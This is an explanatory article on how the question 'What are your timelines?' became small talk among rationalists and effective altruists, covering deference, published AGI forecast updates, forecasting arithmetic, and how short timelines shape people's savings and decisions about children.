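# "What are your timelines?": how a forecasting question became small talk and a sign of belonging

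## What the question means, who asks it and what an answer signals

"What are your timelines?" is a common way to start a conversation among people in the San Francisco Bay Area who build artificial intelligence or worry about it. The speaker wants to know when the other person expects AI to match or surpass humans. People usually answer with a calendar year, often without explaining how they arrived at it.

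Guests at Katja Grace's dinners in Berkeley open conversations by asking "What are your timelines?" Grace is the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a nonprofit that studies what advanced AI might do to the world. Guests also ask "What's your p(doom)?", meaning the probability that the other person puts on AI wiping out humanity or doing comparable damage. At one dinner in November 2023, Paul Crowley, a cryptographer, gave a figure well above 80%. The others were wary of naming a number and left it to Grace, who would say only that hers was between 10% and 90%.

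Many people who ask the question are rationalists or effective altruists, two movements that overlap, or have friends who are. Rationalists want to reason better and avoid common errors in thinking. Their community grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and they meet online at the forum LessWrong. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and they meet online at the EA Forum. Both movements took the danger from advanced AI seriously years before ChatGPT. Some members now work at the AI companies and go to the same parties as members who work at nonprofits that want those companies stopped.

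What counts as soon depends on the social circle. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in an essay that even "long" timelines have become short. A commenter under *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* objected that this held only for people Toner knew of in tech circles.

### What the number stands for

A timeline can lead up to any milestone, such as a hit song or a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, but people usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. People define AGI differently. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), counts a system as AGI once it is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Someone with a stricter definition could agree with Alexander about everything that will happen and still name a later year. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group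 PauseAI US, complained in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that it was no longer clear what the timelines were leading up to. Elmore thought that AGI had more or less arrived, and wondered whether people now meant superintelligence or some point of no return.

A single year can summarize a forecast in more than one way. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2036 and a 90% chance by the end of 2070, and thinks 2030 is the most likely single year. The forecaster's median is 2036, because AGI is as likely to come by then as after, and the mode is 2030, the most likely year. The 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2070. All of these describe the same beliefs, and a guest who hears only "2030" or only "2036" may not know whether it is a median or a mode.

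People usually give their median, the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Alexander's is 2034, but Alexander also gives a 25% chance by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045, and put the figures in one place to have something to refer people to when they ask.

### A habit older than ChatGPT

By 2018, people concerned with existential risk from AI, the risk that it destroys humanity or its future, were already often asking one another, "By what year do you assign a 50% probability of human-level AGI?" Ben Pace reported this in *A Sketch of Good Communication* and described some typical replies. One person says that the other has not taken enough account of AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself to play Go. Or someone points out that a certain person X gives a 50% chance of AGI in 30 years, and that this ought to count for a lot. Pace would have preferred that people compare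 the reasoning behind their dates. The reply about person X shows that people were already using others' forecasts as arguments.

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Sam Clarke wrote that it was "fashionable" to ask people about their timelines and to have things to say in response (*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*). In a comment under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky recalled yelling at people to stop "trading their stupid little timelines as if they were astrological signs". He added that people had since switched to trading p(doom).

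That fits what Nicole Levin describes in *The doom scale*. After almost a year at an AI startup in San Francisco, she had heard "What's your p-doom?" at many parties, asked as casually as a remark about the weather. In one conversation, a product manager gives his or her own figure as 35, says a colleague is at around 60, and then lists the figures of Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Yudkowsky. The colleague at 60 had just bought a Tesla, and the product manager wondered aloud whether he believed his own number. When Levin's turn came, she wondered what "the end" was supposed to cover, saw no way to avoid answering, and settled on maybe twenty because she is an optimist by nature. This is a single opinion piece about a related question, but it shows someone producing a number because the people around her expect one.

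Yudkowsky may have buried the older question too soon, since Alexander was still answering it in 2026.

People in the scene also make fun of it. In *Even More Bay Area House Party*, one of a series of satirical stories by Alexander, the narrator comes upon a huddle of guests and thinks "Good old AI Circle, they never change." In Alexander's *The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party* (2026), a man who left AI for mining complains that geologists are as cliquish as AI nerds, with "their own set of ingroup tells and shibboleths". Both stories mock a crowd whose talk is predictable and hard for outsiders to join, though neither jokes about the timelines question itself.

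By 2024 fans of the series had thrown a party on its theme, which the host describes in *Contra Ngo et al Every Every Bay Area House Party Bay Area*. Guests wore tags with their name, job title and LessWrong karma, the score a user earns from other people's votes. One reader of the account preferred its phrase "Time to AGI, in weeks" to the usual estimate in years.

The host's favourite moment involved an Orthodox rabbi who had never heard of either movement. The guests eagerly began explaining by asking which of the philosopher Peter Singer's books he had read. The rabbi eventually summed up what he had gathered, which was that they tithe, make pilgrimages to conferences, and believe that a superhuman power will bring either total destruction or universal peace. He said it sounded a little like a cult, and several guests shouted "Yes!!" The teller has polished this comic story, but the timelines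 question also separates insiders from outsiders, though more mildly. A person who can answer it without asking what "timelines" means has shown that they have spent time in these circles.

### Whose number is it?

An answer may reveal whom the speaker listens to, as well as whether they know the vocabulary. Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who report timelines had worked out a view for themselves. Forum users call such a view an independent impression, or an inside view. They call it deference when someone adopts another person's forecast because they trust that person's judgement.

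Clarke did not object to deference itself. Most people have some inclination to defer on AI risk, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* describes this as reasonable, especially for those who do not yet know much about AI. The problem is that people repeat a date without saying that they took it from someone else. If Alice takes her date from a well-known forecaster, Bob takes his from Alice, and both say "2040" at a party, a third guest hears what seem to be two independent opinions, though both came from the forecaster. Clarke worried that everyone might be updating on everyone else in this way, while all their knowledge went back to the same ten or so people. The community could then come to think it had the question pretty well worked out.

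Clarke's modest remedy was for people to say whom they are deferring to. In one of the sample answers, the speaker admits to having no view of their own and not knowing whom to defer to. That answer would probably not be welcome as small talk, which may be part of the problem.

Clarke ran a survey along with the post, asking people whom they deferred to most on timelines, then second and third most. *Deference on AI timelines* reports the answers of 91 users of the two forums. The most common were "myself", meaning the respondent's own inside view, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy who had written a long forecasting report. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo (later known for the scenario *AI 2027*), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky (who ran Open Philanthropy). Each of these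 was roughly twice as common as any answer further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

Clarke and a colleague grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report into one cluster because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who deferred to all three people was therefore relying on fewer independent views than it seemed.

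The 91 answers are limited evidence. Anyone could respond, so the sample is probably not representative even of forum users. Respondents ranked their sources but did not say how much weight they gave each one. And nobody knows how much people must read before a borrowed view becomes their own, so two people with the same habits might have ticked different boxes.

The survey may understate deference, because the count for "myself" may be inflated. One commenter suspected that people with inside views had more reason to take part, because it is cool to say that you have one. Another thought that even anonymous respondents might not want to admit to themselves that they had none, and suggested reading the results as an answer to "Who do people claim to defer to?" If these commenters are right, prestige comes from having reasons for a forecast rather than from naming a particular year, which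 puts a little social pressure on people to claim an inside view.

However, the first of these commenters had expected less variety in the list of names, and the survey does not show a community that follows one person.

A little arithmetic shows why the copying matters. Suppose that n people each name a year, that each person's error has a typical size of s years (a standard deviation), and that any two people's errors have correlation r. If r is 0, one person's mistake tells you nothing about another's; if r is 1, everyone makes the same mistake. When you average the answers, each person contributes an error of their own, and each pair contributes the part that the two share. Adding these up gives

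error of the average = s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

Suppose there are ten answers and s = 10 years. With r = 0, the error of the average is 3.2 years, down from 10 for a single answer. With r = 0.8, it is 9.1 years, and the ten answers are worth about as much as 1.2 independent ones. A hundred answers bring the error down to 1 year if they are independent, but only to 9.0 if r stays at 0.8, and no number of answers gets it below 8.9. These numbers are illustrative, and the survey did not measure r, but they show how large the mistake Clarke worries about could be. If r is 0.8, a guest who hears ten similar dates and takes them for independent will think the community knows the answer to within about three years, when it knows it only to within about nine.

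*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026) describes a newcomer's difficulty in choosing between forecasters who all seemed cleverer and better informed than the author. The author half-jokingly considered assigning each forecaster a face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around whichever timeline came up, but came to think this was a mistake. Choosing experts already requires judgement, since a person might trust superforecasters for their unusually good record at prediction or the heads of AI companies for their inside information. Surveys and prediction markets also depend on participants forming their views independently, so someone who copies the aggregate makes it slightly worse for the next person. The author's revised advice was to keep deferring, but to read enough to know why.

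### The charge of social pressure

The copying described so far might be innocent. A harsher view is that people name particular years because they benefit from naming them.

Pace described a mild version, in which some people who can't follow the reasoning of an expert or high-status person agree anyway, to look as if they know what they are talking about. One reader replied that they very often felt pressure to agree with whoever they were talking to, because agreeing feels nicer and more cooperative.

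Forum users have accused young people in particular of using short timelines as a badge of belonging. Someone who says "my timelines are five years, what should I do?" seems to be claiming that AI will arrive by then, that they believe this, and that they want to act on it. Sceptics doubt the last two claims as much as the first. They say that when you press the speaker, especially for the year by which AGI is 90% likely, you learn that the number came from somebody else or from a gut feeling. But a student who repeats Kokotajlo's date may simply trust Kokotajlo, and a listener can't tell that trust from a wish to belong.

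The most hostile version, which has circulated on LessWrong since 2019, treats short timelines as something close to a scam. It argues that people who say AI is near can justify larger budgets. Henry Markram, for example, predicted in 2009 that his team would simulate a human brain within ten years, and went on to get large sums from the European Union. Fear of a rival also helps raise money, as when Japan's plan for intelligent computers helped American researchers win funding in the 1980s. The argument also objects to how the field treats critics. After Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in 1965, colleagues at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. When Gary Marcus criticised deep learning half a century later, researchers complained that he had no alternative to offer. On this view, if critics must have their own recipe for AGI, people will hear only from those who claim to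 have one. Proponents of the charge think most of the people involved are engaged in motivated reasoning, which they don't notice in themselves, rather than lying.

Critics replied that a similar story could "prove" bias in any direction. An anecdote supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely to turn up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. In a field as large as AI, someone who went looking could find vested interests and badly treated dissenters whichever way the overall pressure ran. The critics also noted that many advocates of short timelines worked at nonprofits rather than companies with a product to sell, though nonprofits have to raise money too. Defenders of the charge answered that they could not have built an equally good case for the opposite bias without lying, and that courts do not throw out a case just because a clever lawyer can argue anything.

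The opposite case appeared in 2025, when Yudkowsky, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused Open Philanthropy of having favoured the view that AI was decades away and unlikely to ruin everything. He argued that grantees tell a funder what it wants to hear, and that when Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its mind, the prize money went to essays arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. People who knew the organisation from inside disagreed, saying that many of the staff had expected AI within 30 years and that much of the safety funding went to projects meant for that situation. One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the funder said they took short timelines seriously but did not want this known in case it drew others into building AI.

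The two charges can both be partly true, since a company looking for investors and a foundation looking for respectability face different temptations. But the second charge weakens the first, because it shows that the opposite story can be supported with incentives and anecdotes of about the same quality. Later events also count against the 2019 version. Its proponents doubted that AGI was near, and another commenter in the 2025 dispute pointed out that the wider world, including superforecasters, had massively underestimated AI progress in the 2020s. That does not settle whether people repeat a date to fit in, since they can do so even when the date is right.

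Elmore's less sinister explanation is that people keep talking about timelines because they would like to have the right answer and because it "feels like a game". A commenter defended the forecasters, whose work had helped get governments to pay attention, and mentioned in passing that their models sometimes imply longer timelines than the vibes from AI companies and Bay Area house parties. If so, pressure to sound urgent could explain the gap, but so could the presence of party guests who had already seen the AI models due out next year.

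Others complain that sceptics are unwelcome and that members of the community encourage each other to give shorter and shorter timelines. Some insiders agree that timelines have become a dividing line between tightly knit groups, and that it is hard to debate them with someone whose timelines are short. They attribute this more to fear than to policing of opinion, since people who expect to die within a few years find it hard to stay calm. Sceptics do get some hearing. One such complaint, posted on the EA Forum in April 2025, drew more than fifty comments, including an offer to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

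Nearly all of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who have a side in the quarrel. The only numbers are Clarke's, and they measure whom people say they follow, not why. A participant in the 2019 dispute proposed asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying about timelines. One could also ask the same guests for their forecast twice, once privately on paper and once aloud in front of their friends, and check whether they give an earlier year aloud.

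## Posts that announce a change of timelines

Some forecasters publish their dates and post a "timelines update" when they change their minds. Readers can then check whether the dates have moved, which they can't do with unrecorded answers at parties. A complete update names the milestone, gives the old and new numbers, explains the change, and perhaps says what the author will now do differently, though many authors leave out this last part. Readers often drop the milestone when they repeat the number, which does more harm, because the same person can expect AI to replace programmers in 2028 and other desk workers in 2033.

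### Cotra's update of 2022

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two people named most often in Clarke's survey, wrote an early update that has all these parts. Her milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change a whole civilisation. For her 2020 report she estimated how much computation the human brain performs, what it would take to train an AI model of comparable size, and when somebody could afford to do so. She put the chance at about 15% by 2036, with a median near 2050. In August 2022 she revised this to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median near 2040.

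The change for 2036 is the easiest to interpret because the date stays fixed. The odds roughly tripled, from 15:85 to 35:65. Cotra was in effect claiming that what she had seen and thought of since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

Cotra's most important reason had more to do with the milestone itself than with news about AI. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do almost anything a remote worker can, including scientific research. By 2022 she had kept the milestone's name but lowered the bar, because she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, and the faster research would soon produce the rest. If researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI tools that made the whole field ten times faster would cut that to one. One reader objected that AI research depends heavily on computing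 power as well as on people, so automating the people's work would speed it up much less than she supposed.

The lower bar also reduced the estimated cost of training. Cotra had assumed that a transformative AI must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, which might require practising on tasks that last hours. An AI that mainly writes machine-learning code might not need this. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, equivalent to about eight years of hardware progress at the rate she assumed. And AI models had kept improving as companies made them larger, although that improvement might have stalled.

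Some evidence can lengthen or shorten a forecast, depending on the forecaster's method. Researchers had found that the most compute-efficient way to train a model used more data than people had thought. Cotra counted this as a reason for longer timelines, because her method fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data. This baffled a reader, who thought a more efficient way to train AI ought to bring it closer. The finding would have shortened the timelines of someone who started from a target level of performance.

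Cotra openly described social pressures both for and against shortening her timelines. A big change would make her earlier views look less reasonable, which tempted her to change them too little. But most of her friends already had a strong gut feeling that timelines were short, and short timelines helped justify the careers they had staked on AI risk. For two years, people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long. Hardly anyone had told her they were too short, although most economists and AI researchers would have said so.

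She did not expect to do very much differently, except that she would be less sheepish about urgency when she tried to recruit people.

One reader noticed that Cotra's numbers implied that the probability of transformative AI would rise by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and then by only 1 point a year until 2050. Cotra defended some slowdown, arguing that companies were rapidly increasing their spending on training and would find it hard to keep doing so if it had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s. Another reader accepted this but doubted that anyone could know the slowdown would come right around 2040.

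Most people probably saw the update in a shorter form. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, shared it on the EA Forum as a change in the median. A commenter asked for the title to also include the 15% chance of TAI by 2030, so that nobody would conclude that "we're ok until 2040".

Matthew Barnett, another forecaster in these circles, called an early post of this kind simply *Updating my AI timelines*.

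### Updates every quarter

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has made these once-occasional posts a regular series. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, each publish their own medians, and since early 2026 they have aimed to do so every quarter.

They use several milestones. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and also call it Top-Expert-Dominating AI. An earlier milestone is the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

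| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

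Between January and April, Kokotajlo cut about a year and a half from his forecast for each milestone. Someone who had heard "December 2030" from him in January and "mid 2028" in April might think he had cut two and a half years, but those dates were for different milestones.

A good part of the change in Lifland's timelines came from corrections to his group's own calculations. His median for AGI was 2032 in December 2024, when an early version of the group's forecasting model gave shorter timelines than he expected and AI did better than he would have guessed on a test of research engineering. In April 2025, two variants of the model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 and 2028. Lifland did not fully trust them, so he set his own median for that milestone at 2030 and for AGI a year later, at 2031. He moved his AGI median to 2033 that July, partly because the group had corrected its model,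 and to 2035 in November, when a new model gave its first results.

Lifland has forgotten why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but he thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time with people whose timelines were shorter. Forecasters rarely admit this kind of influence in public, and it is exactly what Clarke worried about. In 2021, when his median for transformative AI was 2060, Lifland had leaned towards longer timelines, reasoning that people drawn to AI safety are biased towards short ones.

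Kokotajlo's record goes back further, to 2018, when his rough median was 2070. In early 2020 it was 2050, and by that November he gave a 50% chance that a point of no return would come by 2030. His median for AGI was 2029 in 2021. It fell to 2027 in December 2022, after he joined OpenAI, and stayed there until February 2025.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed the previous year's drift towards later dates. The main evidence came from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months, and Lifland every four and a half. Both had previously said five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months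 per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The new threshold is a judgement, and another forecaster could have kept the old one after seeing the same model.

By August the group had found other ways to reach a date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains the simplest one, in which a forecaster estimates how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolates. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. His overall median of November 2027 also drew on the full model and other evidence.

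Surveys of Anthropic's employees had suggested a doubling time closer to three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because he deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He said so, as Clarke had asked people to do, but his deference means the three men's dates are not fully independent.

In August, the AI Futures Project also began to assume in its forecasts that no government or company would slow AI down on purpose. It had never settled this before, so the August figures are a little harder to compare with the earlier ones, even for the same milestone.

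The group described its August timelines as not much changed, but less than three months later it published a much more alarming update. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, in his August forecast, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

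The November post used another milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, defined as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 between 35% and 65%. They called for an urgent pause or slowdown across the industry. They had written quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would overturn the conclusion.

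Others changed their timelines at the same time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from the same METR report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She now works at METR but had no part in the investigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected further updates, including one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. A reader who saw five such posts in a fortnight was mostly seeing reactions to a single report about one company.

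### Greenblatt's round trip

During 2025 Greenblatt's median for AI fully automating AI research moved from about January 2032 to January 2034. The date by which he gave it a 25% chance moved from about July 2028 to July 2030. He announced this partly because people seemed to think he had changed his mind a great deal, while he thought the change was moderate. He had to reconstruct some of the older figures from a comment he had written at the time.

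He also gave a median of January 2032 for a lower milestone, AI that speeds up research as much as having a company's staff work ten times faster. Anyone who compared that date with his old one for full automation would have mistakenly concluded that his forecast hadn't changed all year.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives some of Greenblatt's reasons. GPT-5 probably was not built on a much better base model, which suggested that OpenAI saw weak returns from making one. Also, if the length of tasks AI could do doubled every 170 days, AI would need four more years to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Greenblatt thought automation might start to speed up research substantially at roughly that point.

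In 2026 he partly reversed that change. He had expected progress that year to be a bit slower than in 2025, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) he expected it to be a good deal faster, because AI had turned out to be more useful than he had thought. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a commenter, apparently Greenblatt, first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking at his own numbers more carefully, he decided that he was close to Lifland on both the Automated Coder and AGI. He noted that his views were not very stable on reflection.

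### When a moving date means something

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and thinks that next year's evidence is equally likely to take this to 10% or to 30%. The average is 20%, so the forecast is coherent. If she thought the evidence would take her to either 20% or 40%, the average would be 30%, and she ought to say 30% today. In general,

probability today = expected value of the probability tomorrow

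A coherent forecaster can expect to change her mind but can't predict in which direction. If her probability for a fixed date keeps rising, she has probably been updating too little each time.

In 2022 Cotra had named a motive for doing that. In March 2026 she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She had guessed in January that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for the model before it. The estimate was very rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, but she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

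But a few moves in one direction are weak evidence. A coherent forecaster who starts at 15% has up to a 43% chance of reaching 35%, because that chance multiplied by 35% can't exceed the starting 15%. So Cotra's big change for 2036 isn't by itself a sign of a mistake. Lifland moved his medians earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move were equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen one time in sixteen, which is suggestive. But he then moved them later twice, and among dozens of people who post their timelines, somebody will have a long run by luck.

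Medians bring a further complication, because they can move later when nobody has changed their mind. Take someone who believes that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is 0.9ⁿ, and this falls to one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6

In January 2022 this person's median is August 2028. In January 2026, if AGI hasn't come, it is August 2032. The belief hasn't changed, but a critic could compare the two dates and accuse the forecaster of forever postponing the prediction.

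The probability for a fixed date also falls. In January 2022 the same person gives a 65% chance of AGI by the end of 2031, and after a year without AGI, 61%. This is consistent with the rule about drift, because there was also a 10% chance that AGI would arrive during the year and raise the figure to 100%. Forecasters should expect a slow decline as long as AGI doesn't arrive, and repeated rises are harder to justify.

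Over about one year, Greenblatt's median moved two years later. Under this constant-chance assumption, the passage of time explains only one of those two years. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 for two years. He may have put little probability on those two years, or he may have grown more confident as they passed, in which case his view changed even though his median didn't.

### Scoring the forecasts

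Most dates for AGI will take years to check, but shorter-range forecasts have already come due. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

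Todd also scored himself. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd blamed his habit of averaging the faster trend with the older one. He also blamed his habit of treating each extra point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain, when a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

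The largest miss was in mathematics. In a survey of more than a thousand AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would not solve something like a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

Forecasters did better on some other questions. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment so far. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for that year's benchmarks mostly look good. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though participants underestimated a test of hacking skill by 20 points. Todd's many misses are also less independent than they look, since a forecaster who doubted the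 faster trend would last would have been too low on nearly everything. The misses are good evidence that people reacted too slowly to that acceleration, but weaker evidence that they will react too slowly to the next one.

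## Savings, children and careers on short timelines

Forecasters who announce new timelines often don't say what they will do differently. By 2018, Qiaochu Yuan, a LessWrong user, had for some years been asking people whether they were saving for retirement. He explained on the forum that year that he thought people tended not to connect their timelines with their daily lives, and that their answers showed him whose financial decisions matched their stated timelines.

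Yuan had started by calling timelines "the decision-relevant question". He argued that if little enough time is left, saving for old age is pointless, having children may be irresponsible, and dangerous hobbies make more sense. If a skydive carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, someone with 40 years to live loses about three and a half hours of life, on average, by jumping, while someone with five years left loses about 26 minutes.

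Benjamin Hoffman, who posts as Benquo, replied that this helped explain why people take the rationalists for an apocalypse cult. If they believed their own account of AI, he would have expected them to care most about how to make the change go well, but Yuan was asking how soon the end would come. He suggested that urgency has social uses, because factions can form around a shared sense of how little time is left, and people who already trust a leader defer more readily in an emergency, as in wartime or a doomsday cult. Yuan conceded that timelines were only one relevant question among several, but he objected to what he read as an indirect accusation that he was trying to make people defer to him. Other users disagreed about whether Hoffman had accused Yuan of anything.

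Hoffman's mechanism is plausible, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence that it had produced anyone's forecast, and a real emergency would also make people defer. Yuan's test has a different weakness, which is that people who pass it by no longer saving get to enjoy spending more money this year.

### Saving for retirement

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. He puts nothing into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he said in The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a similar rationale. He expects everything to be fully automated by the time he could draw on a retirement fund, "if we're around". So savings could become useless because everyone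 is dead, or because machines produce so much that nobody needs them.

Soares had not changed his mind a year later. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares still has the 401(k) he opened at Google but last paid into it about ten years ago. Soares now thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left.

A rough sum shows how pessimistic a person must be before saving stops making sense. If money grows by 5% a year after inflation, then over 28 years each dollar becomes

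1.05²⁸ ≈ 3.9 dollars

If there is a 25% chance that savings will still matter by then, each dollar saved has an expected value of 0.25 × $3.90 ≈ $0.98, about what the person put in. Someone who cares equally about a dollar spent now and a dollar spent in old age would therefore stop saving only if they were at least 75% sure that the money would be useless. That is a risk of about 4.8% a year, spread evenly. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance each year and thinks it would make savings worthless should expect to get back only about 20 cents on the dollar.

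The calculation leaves out several things, most of which favour saving. An extra dollar matters more to people when they are poorer. If someone without savings would have to live on half their present income, and each extra dollar would then be worth twice as much to them, even a 13% chance of needing the money is enough to justify saving. An employer who adds 50 cents to every dollar saved lowers the required chance from 25% to 17%, and tax relief lowers it too. But people may need their money before they retire, and some accounts penalise early withdrawals. A user in the EA Forum thread *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* pointed out that this is less of a problem with a Roth account, which spares savers capital gains tax and lets them withdraw what they have paid in.

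The sum also assumes that AI can only make savings less valuable. If AI takes people's jobs but property rights stay intact, people with capital will be much better off than people without it. A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* expected that savings would then buy more, because most consumer goods would become far cheaper, though perhaps not land or rent. The commenter doubted that most readers had time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives, but still recommended an emergency fund.

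In another thread, *How has internalising a post-AGI world affected your current*, a commenter believed, without citing a source, that many researchers at RAND, the American defence think tank, had declined to save for retirement during part of the Cold War. The commenter advised saving anyway, because it isn't that expensive and someone who is wrong only about the timing "could have a remarkably bad time".

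One EA Forum user's timelines shortened by about 20 years within a few months. The user compared this to receiving a terminal diagnosis and went into counselling. This person still saves for retirement, but spends more freely and throws more parties. Another user has opted out of workplace pensions.

Parents face a similar decision about college funds. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon, whose children were then 8 and 6. The couple were not saving for college because they expected AI to become smarter than most humans, and they spent some of the money on an expensive extra holiday. Their decision depended on college no longer being worthwhile by the mid-2030s, which could happen without any catastrophe.

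Yuan's question is therefore a poor test of whether people believe the timelines they state. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance of making savings worthless before they retire has short timelines by most people's standards, but should still save according to the calculation above.

### Having children

A LessWrong user who had always wanted children wrote that thinking about having them had become distressing as AI seemed to get closer. The user asked whether the children would suffer, and whether that would be the parent's fault for bringing them into the world. Another user, asking whether to have a baby in 2024, quoted a post in which Yudkowsky wondered whether the last person who would grow up to be employable at intellectual work had been born in 2016 or 2020.

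Most of the replies encouraged them to go ahead. Several people disagreed that a child's happiness depends on having a long future. One remembered a happy childhood of books and games, with no thought of the future. Others pointed out that for most of history parents expected to lose some of their children young, and had them anyway. Someone who had worked at MIRI for about four years was having a child that year, and described that crowd as roughly the doomiest of forecasters.

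Julia Wise, who is raising children herself, makes the case at more length in *Raising children on the eve of AI*. She thinks a reasonably happy life that ends early is better than never being born. Most children seem to her to be having a pretty good time by about age one, so even another five or ten years would be well worth having. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. But she assumes the worst outcome is death, rather than some kind of dystopia or torture, and admits she hasn't properly thought through those possibilities.

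Her children's answer doesn't settle much, because nobody can ask the children other couples decided not to have. One commenter on LessWrong rejected the premise, could not see how anyone would be satisfied with less than a hundred years of life, and thought it better for fewer people to die. The disagreement is about whether creating a happy person benefits that person. If it does, the benefit can outweigh the harm of an early death and make a short life worth starting, but otherwise nothing offsets that harm.

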